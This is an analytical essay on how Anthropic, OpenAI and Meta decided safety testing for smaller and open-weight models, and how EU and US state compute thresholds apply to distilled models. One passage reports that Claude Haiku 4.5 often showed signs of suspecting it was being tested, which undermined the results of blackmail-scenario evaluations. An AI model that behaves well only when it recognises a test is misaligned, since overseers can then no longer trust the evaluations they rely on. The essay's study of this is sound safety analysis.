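Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It matched Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, at coding for a third of the price. Anthropic said Haiku was also more than twice as fast, and better at some tasks, such as operating a computer. Augment, which makes coding tools, reported that Haiku achieved 90% of the new Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance in Augment's own tests, though this was one of the customer comments that Anthropic chose to print.

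A year earlier, Anthropic could release Claude 3.5 Haiku under ASL-2 without reporting dangerous-capability tests because every Claude model was then under ASL-2. By October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both under ASL-3, so showing that Haiku 4.5 was weaker than them would no longer be enough to justify ASL-2.

Anthropic ran tests meant to rule out the need for ASL-3 on Haiku, though it could have avoided them by giving Haiku the same safeguards as its larger models. It also compared Haiku with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic wanted to show that D(Haiku) ≤ D(Sonnet 4) and D(Sonnet 4) < T. Unlike the comparison of Cedar with Birch, this one starts from a model below the threshold, so it is valid if both inequalities hold.

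### The tests and the scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports only automated tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran them on several versions of the model, including some without training to refuse harmful requests, and published the results for the version that scored highest on most tests. The difference between that version's scores and those of the released model was not statistically significant.

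The main biological tests were questions about laboratory work and virology, two long virology tasks, and a task on evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Autonomy, here the ability to do long software tasks without help, had one test with a stated threshold of 50%. The cybersecurity test used 32 professional-level hacking challenges, and a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

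| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | An ASL-3 model, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 | |
| Biological sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 | |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 | |
| Scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 | |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 | |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Opus 4.1: 0.85 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | |
| Screening evasion, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | Sonnet 4.5: 0.97 |
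| Screening evasion, criterion 4 | 0.50 | Not given | Sonnet 4.5: 0.42 |
| Hard software tasks | 36.6% | 36.7% | |
| Hacking challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 | |

(The first four rows are parts of a single test, and both Haiku and Sonnet 4 had the maximum score on the other three criteria for screening evasion.)

Haiku matched Sonnet 4 on the software tasks used to test autonomy, scoring 13 points below the threshold, and solved seven fewer hacking challenges than Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so Anthropic could consider the hacking result, but that result alone could not have moved Haiku to ASL-3.

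The biological results are less clear. Anthropic wrote that Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five tests. This is clearly true of long virology task 2, but it overstates the gap on the laboratory questions, where Haiku scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower on three parts and 0.09 higher on the fourth. Averaged over the four parts, the models scored 0.57 and 0.58.

Haiku did better than Sonnet 4 on the other two tests, so D(Haiku) ≤ D(Sonnet 4) fails there. It scored 0.76 on long virology task 1, about two-thirds of the way from Sonnet 4's score to that of Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said the gain came mainly from the sequence-design part of the task, where Haiku was still "well below" the larger models. But Haiku scored 0.87 on that part, closer to Opus 4.1's 0.99 than to Sonnet 4's 0.70. Haiku even outscored Sonnet 4.5 on the one screening criterion that recent models were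 still far from mastering.

Anthropic answered that Haiku scored only 0.19 on the sequence part of the other long task, against Sonnet 4's 0.69, and so could not be reliably good at sequence design. It also noted that Haiku did not reliably pass the screening criterion. These replies are reasonable if making a weapon requires success at every stage. The overall scores on the long tasks also seem to depend on success at both parts, since they are close to the product of the two parts' scores (0.19 × 0.87 is about 0.17).

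However, someone with access to both Haiku and Sonnet 4 could use each where it was stronger. When Haiku went on sale, the best score available under ASL-2 rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on long virology task 1 and stayed at 0.58 on task 2. The increase may not matter much in practice, but comparing one model with another does not reveal it.

Anthropic's conclusion that ASL-2 was enough therefore rested more on its judgement of the results as a whole than on the simple argument that Haiku was no more capable than Sonnet 4. That judgement is harder to assess because Anthropic did not print the biological thresholds beside the scores. It referred readers to the Sonnet 4.5 system card instead, so nobody can tell from the Haiku card alone how far below ASL-3 the model was.

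The Claude Haiku 4.5 system card referred readers to the Sonnet 4.5 system card for details, so readers can't tell from the Haiku card alone how far below ASL-3 the model was.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not run any expensive tests that needed human participants on Claude Haiku 4.5. These include human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic also dropped tests on which models already scored too high for the results to be informative. Government partners had tested Sonnet 4.5 before release, but Anthropic did not arrange this for Haiku because it did not consider Haiku a frontier model.

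Several findings could have shown that this lighter assessment was wrong, such as automated scores matching those of the ASL-3 models. Anthropic published the results that came closest to matching. It also ran its tests for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, and reported that Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them, but it did not give the figures.

Haiku 4.5 might help novices much more than its automated scores on virology questions suggest, because it is fast, cheap and explains things patiently. It might also help them less, because it makes mistakes a beginner can't spot. Anthropic ran no trial with novices to find out. That omission is easier to defend for a model that resembles Sonnet 4 on every test than for one that beats it on two out of five.

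Anthropic also chose a lighter assessment of Haiku's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, because Haiku did not appear to advance the capability frontier. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, Haiku did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. But it showed clear signs of suspecting a test in about 9% of them, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. The same suspicion largely invalidated the results from a separate set of scenarios involving blackmail and other extreme acts.

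Haiku may therefore have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Anthropic had investigated this possibility in Sonnet 4.5 by examining the model's internal workings. It skipped that step for Haiku to save the effort for frontier models, and relied partly on the encouraging results for Sonnet 4.5. Those results are weaker evidence about Haiku's behaviour than about its capacity for harm, because a less capable model can usually do less harm, but there is no similar reason to expect it to behave better. Anthropic acknowledged some real uncertainty, but thought it very unlikely that Haiku's recognition of tests was hiding anything urgent.

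### Exemption by rank and lighter safeguards after testing

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 4.26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Customers benefited from this drop, which came from the model's training as well as the lighter safeguards at its ASL level. Both models gave a harmless response to more than 99% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules. Their responses to these requests differed mainly on scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons, where Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave general information that the older model would have refused to give. Anthropic judged the information too vague to be harmful, and said it was working on more consistent refusals.

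Judging Claude Haiku 4.5 by rank alone, Anthropic could have released it under ASL-2 without testing for dangerous capabilities. Comparing it only with the ASL-3 flagship could not have ruled out any of those capabilities, so a cautious developer would have copied the flagship's safeguards. Anthropic instead tested for the capabilities directly and settled on ASL-2, the same safeguards it would have chosen by rank. It also published two results that were evidence against this conclusion, which let others dispute it.

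OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 was below High. But exempting the model from a safety report because it ranked below the frontier would have made a mistake hard to discover. If GPT-4.1 had been unusually good at one dangerous task, as Haiku was at long virology task 1, OpenAI's customers would have had no published score showing it.

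## Since August 2025: publishing the weights of models behind the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic ran GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on computers they controlled. If either company had misjudged the risk, it could have added a filter, banned a customer or switched the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options, so publishing a weak model can be a harder decision than selling access to a stronger one.

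### Why open weights change the decision

People who download the weights run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask or notice a pattern of misuse. Many of a hosted model's protections are separate programs that check requests and answers, and people who run the model themselves can leave these out. The model itself may be trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that.

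In the earlier example, Cedar was less dangerous than Birch, but it would be the riskier release if its developer published the weights. Both models are over the threshold, and only Cedar's users could remove the safeguards. The developer of an open model therefore has to show that the model is safe enough without safeguards.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker might use it

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. On OpenAI's main benchmarks the larger model beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, so it was behind the company's frontier.

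OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, tested as published, did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. High is the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. That result might have been enough for a hosted model, but OpenAI recognised that attackers could retrain an open model to cause harm, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. It then investigated whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

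To answer the first question, OpenAI made malicious versions of the model and kept them private. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data. OpenAI gave one version extra training in biology and the ability to browse the web, and trained the other on hacking challenges. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these versions still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

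The biological results came closest to the High threshold. The biology version was good at answering written questions about biological threats, but did not reach the High indicators for fixing complex laboratory procedures. On 108 questions about faulty procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. On separate virology questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. The model also works only with text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the information is visual.

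OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. Its changes included adding a test of how well the model fixes laboratory procedures and more training data on that skill.

This is a much better basis for an open release than testing the published model alone. In the earlier notation, OpenAI showed that D(gpt-oss after malicious training) ≤ D(o3) < T, which covers the model an attacker might end up with. But the finding depends on the training methods of August 2025. If someone finds a better method in 2027, they can apply it to the same weights. OpenAI could then retest a hosted model and withdraw it, but retesting gpt-oss could not undo its release.

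OpenAI also used the larger model's results to rule out High capability in gpt-oss-20b, since it ran these tests only on the larger model. That was reasonable, because the larger model was below High even after malicious training. The two models were close on some skills, though, with the smaller scoring 60.7% to the larger's 62.4% at repairing software, and 71.5% to 80.1% on PhD-level science questions.

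### What gpt-oss added to existing open models

For its second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open models on biological tests. It began with a version of DeepSeek's R1 and added two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through the review. On most of the tests, at least one of these models scored close to the malicious version of gpt-oss.

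The comparison was strict on gpt-oss because OpenAI gave it extra biology training and web access, and gave the other models neither. An attacker who put the same work into Kimi K2 might have got higher scores from it. Still, gpt-oss had the best score on a few tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models, without substantially advancing them. They said their findings on the threshold and on existing open models both contributed to the decision to release.

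### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The marginal-risk argument starts from the fact that a release causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. If an attacker can already download a model that scores 55 on a test of dangerous capabilities, a new open model that scores 54 gives them almost nothing. Withholding the new model would protect almost nobody and deprive honest users of a useful tool. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in 2019.

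The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 47, the threshold is 60, and developers treat an increase of up to 4 points as insignificant. Four companies in turn release models that score 51, 55, 59 and 63. Each can say that its model added only 4 points, but together they have added 16 and crossed the threshold. This resembles the problem of small updates under OpenAI's framework but is harder to fix, because no single company is responsible for the whole increase.

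OpenAI's review is a small example of how the baseline changes as new models come out. If OpenAI had finished the review before the release of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, it would have had to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. The new models made gpt-oss look less significant, though it was no less capable. After August 2025, other developers could add gpt-oss to their own comparisons.

The best reply is to use marginal risk only alongside a fixed threshold. In the example, the fourth company would have to stop at 60 even though it was adding only 4 points. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by also requiring the malicious versions to stay below its High threshold. For biology, that threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so it doesn't rise as new models appear.

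This reply works only while every developer of strong open models respects the threshold. If one publishes a model that scores 63, the next company can argue that releasing its own model with the same score adds nothing, and it will be right about the immediate effect. Anthropic rejected that argument for its own models in 2023. A company that accepts it can still avoid causing extra harm, but its threshold no longer stops it from matching what a less careful competitor has already released.

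### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a larger model, and compressed it to run on a single consumer graphics card. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needs open models to compete with China's.

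Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, includes rules for publishing a model's weights. Before deciding to publish, Meta promises to train the model further in the dangerous fields to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta must also assume that attackers can retrain the model to defeat its safeguards. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The 2025 version ruled out releasing such a model.

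But these rules apply only to what Meta calls "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It also qualifies if Meta used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. Cedar probably falls outside this definition, because it is weaker than Birch and the developer has found no danger in any model at or below Cedar's level. So a model could be over the threshold and still not count as Frontier AI.

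Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, states that Glimmer is not Frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three fields its framework covers. It tested Glimmer directly only in chemistry and biology. For cybersecurity and loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system), it inferred the rating from Muse Spark 1.0, which was broadly stronger and had the same rating.

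Meta published scores on six chemistry and biology tests, including these four:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

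Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are open models of about the same size, and Kimi K3 is a larger one. Glimmer was roughly level with the first two and below Kimi K3 on all six tests, so Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran tests on the particular obstacles that stop real attackers and again rated the risk moderate or lower, but the card gives no scores for them.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is a fair marginal-risk argument for biology and chemistry, at least on the benchmarks. The inference about cybersecurity is weaker because Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed model, and under Meta's framework a closed model's cybersecurity rating need not include the retraining test. If Meta rated Spark 1.0 for closed use only, the rating doesn't cover what Glimmer could do after an attacker retrained it. Meta could have checked directly with the simple hacking challenges in its framework.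 A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, counts as moderate or lower.

Meta reports no malicious-training test in Glimmer's card, so it published less evidence on this point than OpenAI did for gpt-oss a year earlier. The technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes how Meta trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and respect users' privacy, but its safety section gives no results on catastrophic risks. Meta also recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails, which protect honest businesses and their customers but won't restrain an attacker.

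### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2026 Meta went further and published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's own controls. Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. In TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang explains that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

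Publishing the weights of the previous generation while keeping the newest closed is an open-weight version of selling second-best models. How much risk this adds depends on how far the best open models already trail the closed frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

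The lag may be longer for hacking. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry give a newer estimate of six to seven months, for GLM-5.3 in October.

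All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

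The table shows when other open models would match a model that was at the industry's frontier either five or twelve months before its weights were published, assuming the lag stays constant. The last row doubles Epoch's general estimate of the lag.

| Estimate | Lag | Model from 5 months ago | Model from 12 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 1 month ago | 8 months ago |
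| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | Between 1 month ago and 2 months from now | 5 to 8 months ago |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 1 to 2 months from now | 5 to 6 months ago |
| General ability, if the true lag is double | 8 months | 3 months from now | 4 months ago |

By every estimate, publishing the year-old model adds little to what attackers can do, because they could already have downloaded something as good. The five-month-old model might add nothing, or it might give attackers new abilities up to three months early. Even a short head start could matter in cybersecurity, because defenders need time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. None of these estimates measures biological ability, so they are much less reassuring about biology.

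An average lag also doesn't show how the gap varies by skill. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test that Meta published, below Kimi K3's 85, but Arab 48 reports that it did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. So a developer that releases the weights of its last-generation model still has to compare it with existing open models on each dangerous skill.

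## 2025 and 2026: which smaller models the law covers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta decided for themselves which of their smaller models needed tests and a published report. The European Union and three American states have since made some of this testing and reporting compulsory. Their laws apply to models mainly based on how much computation went into training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. This measure works better for flagship models than for distilled ones, which owe much of their ability to the computation used to train their teacher models.

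### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lower level ordinarily applies to a model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At the higher level, developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

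A model belongs to the higher level if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a smaller model would naturally argue that the model is well behind the best ones, and cite benchmark scores as support. It cannot use the model's safeguards as grounds for an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

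The definition ranks a model against the industry's frontier. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a developer could get an exemption in 2027 for a model that would not have qualified in 2025, even though the model is no less dangerous. The computation threshold, however, stays fixed while developers use more computation in training, so it covers more models each year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

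The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the higher level if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It would need this power if a small model turned out to be unusually dangerous.

### What the Commission counts

The total includes all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, such as initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). The developer must include the computation used to generate text that it later discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

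When counting computation, a developer can leave out what was spent on safety tests, on publicly accessible synthetic data, and on training the teacher model in distillation. Excluding the teacher's computation makes the total easier to calculate but gives it the same weakness as effective compute.

The exclusion does not apply if the smaller model starts from the teacher's own weights, for example when a developer deletes parts of a large model and retrains the rest. The Commission then counts the large model's training in full.

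### When a modified model counts as new

If a developer modifies its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model. The model's lifecycle starts with its first large training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards, so a developer can't avoid its duties by renaming an update. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, but doesn't settle how to treat it. A distilled model seems to count as new if it had its own large training run, whereas a compressed copy of the flagship seems to count as the same model.

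A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't determine or estimate that amount for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports having seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less computation. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without becoming responsible for it under the guidelines.

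The guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is a voluntary code that sets out how developers can meet the systemic-risk duties. A developer that signs must ordinarily have independent evaluators test each model and publish a summary of its findings if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. The Code waives these requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already dealt with. This waiver resembles a carried-over rule-out, except that the earlier model may be over a danger threshold if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

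The developer applies the test to each risk separately, so a model could qualify on harmful manipulation but not on cyberattacks. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The developer first chooses a reference model. This model must have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know its own models well, but for another company's model it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, the developer must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

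It then compares the new model with the reference model in three ways:

1. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm that the reference model could not. It must not foresee any that are materially different.
2. It runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
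3. It checks for other differences, including in design, behaviour, access to tools and safeguards. None of those it knows about may be likely to raise the risk materially.

The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It must also justify the whole comparison to the AI Office in its report on the new model. The relief then applies as follows:

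| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent evaluators before release | Lapses |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Lapses |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Lapses if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
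| Published summary of the report on the model | Lapses |
| Published summary of the developer's safety framework | Lapses only if all its models qualify |
| The developer's own risk assessment | Remains, but it need not repeat work that is still valid |
| Report to the AI Office on the model | Remains |
| Safeguards and reports of serious incidents | Remain |

The Code handles the earlier example of Cedar and Birch sensibly. Birch is over the danger threshold, but it can be the reference model if its strict safeguards make the risk acceptable. Cedar can qualify if it does no better on the relevant benchmarks and has equally strong safeguards. With lighter safeguards, it would probably fail the third comparison. Qualifying lets the developer do less testing and reporting, but doesn't permit it to weaken Cedar's safeguards.

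Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been harder to qualify, if it had needed to. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference model, Haiku would have passed the hacking comparison because it did worse. But it did better on one of the long virology tasks, so Anthropic would have had to argue that this increase was minor and did not materially raise the risk. With Sonnet 4.5 as the reference model, the problem would have been that Haiku had lighter safeguards.

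### Whether the relief is justified

Samwald and colleagues base the relief on proportionality. Developers should examine a model in proportion to its risks and need not repeat assessments that still apply. Repeating them is slow, because the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. The Code also makes allowance for developers that look for a qualified outside evaluator but can't appoint one. If evaluators are that scarce, their time is better spent on a new flagship than on a weaker model with the same protections.

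The developer judges its own model, and the relief removes both the outside tests and the published summary that might reveal a mistake. The AI Office still receives the justification, but customers and independent researchers might see nothing. A developer could therefore comply with the Code and still tell the public as little as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1.

A run of small increases is less of a problem under the Code than under OpenAI's 2025 framework. A model that has used the relief has skipped parts of the full assessment, so it probably can't become a reference model. Each new model would then have to match one that had completed the full assessment or one that predates the Code.

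A slower failure can occur if the reference model loses its status, for example because someone finds it is more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or finish the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model that may be on sale for only about a year, though the developer must act sooner if it concludes that the smaller model's own risks are unacceptable.

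The Code separately exempts a model from its security rules, which protect against theft, if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The argument is about marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that anyone can download for free. Requiring developers to compare the models on each dangerous skill would be safer.

### Three American states

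California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, higher than the EU's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the California and New York laws in detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows their definitions and thresholds, and describes independent audits as its most notable addition.

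| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue at which fuller duties begin | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Required | Required | Required |
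| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In California and New York, any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. A developer above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so enough extra training could bring a smaller model under the law.

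Neither threshold determines when a modified frontier model needs a new report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely leaves this to large developers, which must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI gave itself much the same discretion in 2025 over "significant" increases in capability.

New York's original law covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause. They also removed a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, like California's, focuses on what developers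 must disclose.

New York kept a useful limit on marginal-risk arguments. In assessing catastrophic risk, a developer can disregard information that people could get in a similar form from another source, such as a textbook, but not if that source is a general-purpose AI model. This keeps the baseline from rising each time someone releases a new model. The rule helps only with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

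### One distilled model under every regime

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The teacher is over every threshold, but whether the student is too depends on how the company made it.

The Commission's guidelines give a common formula for the training computation of a language model: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The student might have 33 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, and the teacher might have 1 trillion parameters. Generating text takes about a third as much computation per token as training, or about two operations per parameter. If the teacher wrote all 10 trillion tokens, the company's total under the EU rules would be:

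- Training the student: 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴
- Generating the text: 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion = 2 × 10²⁵
- Total: about 2.2 × 10²⁵

The student's compute is therefore more than twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, almost entirely because generating its training text counts toward the total. It would stay below the threshold if the teacher generated fewer than 4 trillion tokens, including discarded ones, and the student trained on the same text several times. The company could also leave the generated text out of the count if it were publicly accessible, but the student could be just as dangerous in either case.

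| Regime | Student trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs | Student made by shrinking the teacher and retraining it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10²³) | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Presumed covered at 2.2 × 10²⁵; not presumed if the text is public | Presumed covered at about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| California, New York and Illinois (10²⁶) | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
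| New York's repealed distillation clause | Covered if the computation cost more than $5 million | Covered if the computation cost more than $5 million |

The American results are uncertain because the state laws don't specify how to count synthetic data. But the first student stays well below 10²⁶ even if the computation the teacher used to generate its data is included. Making the second would materially modify an existing model, so the company would probably have to add the new computation to the teacher's 3 × 10²⁶.

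New York's repealed clause might not have covered the first student either. Training the student would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes, and would cost $2.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Generating the text would cost at least another $22 million at the same rate, so coverage would have depended on whether that expense counted as part of the distillation.

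In the EU, the legal duties also depend on who made the student. A company that also made the teacher could use it as a reference model and perhaps avoid outside tests. A rival that had only bought the teacher's outputs would not know enough about the teacher to do this. If the rival instead had the teacher's weights and modified them with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have used less than 1% of the teacher's training computation. That is far below the one-third threshold, so the rival would not take on a developer's duties.

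### OpenAI's separate framework for the law

In 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate policy for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code. It covers only models that meet California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a model with systemic risk. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds and can go beyond what the laws require.

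The two policies use similar danger levels. For example, the new framework's Tier 2 for biological weapons closely resembles High in the Preparedness Framework and uses the same 2021 baseline. But a model could reach High and still fall outside the new framework if its training used too little computation.

Under New York's law, a large developer that fails to follow its official framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If OpenAI also uses the Governance Framework as its official framework in New York, it probably won't face these penalties for breaking the promises about smaller models in its Preparedness Framework.

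OpenAI uses the "similarly safe or safer" test only to skip the six-monthly update of a report. It does not mention using the test to avoid outside evaluation or a published summary, and it says it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. Its rule on updates is slightly looser than the Code's. The Code also excuses an update if a model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, whereas OpenAI requires only that capabilities have not "materially changed".

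OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation of any model that doesn't qualify for relief, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's framework is only a summary, though, so its weaker wording doesn't show that the company intends to do less.

### What is in force in late 2026

The EU's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

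Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress or the courts intervene first. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley.

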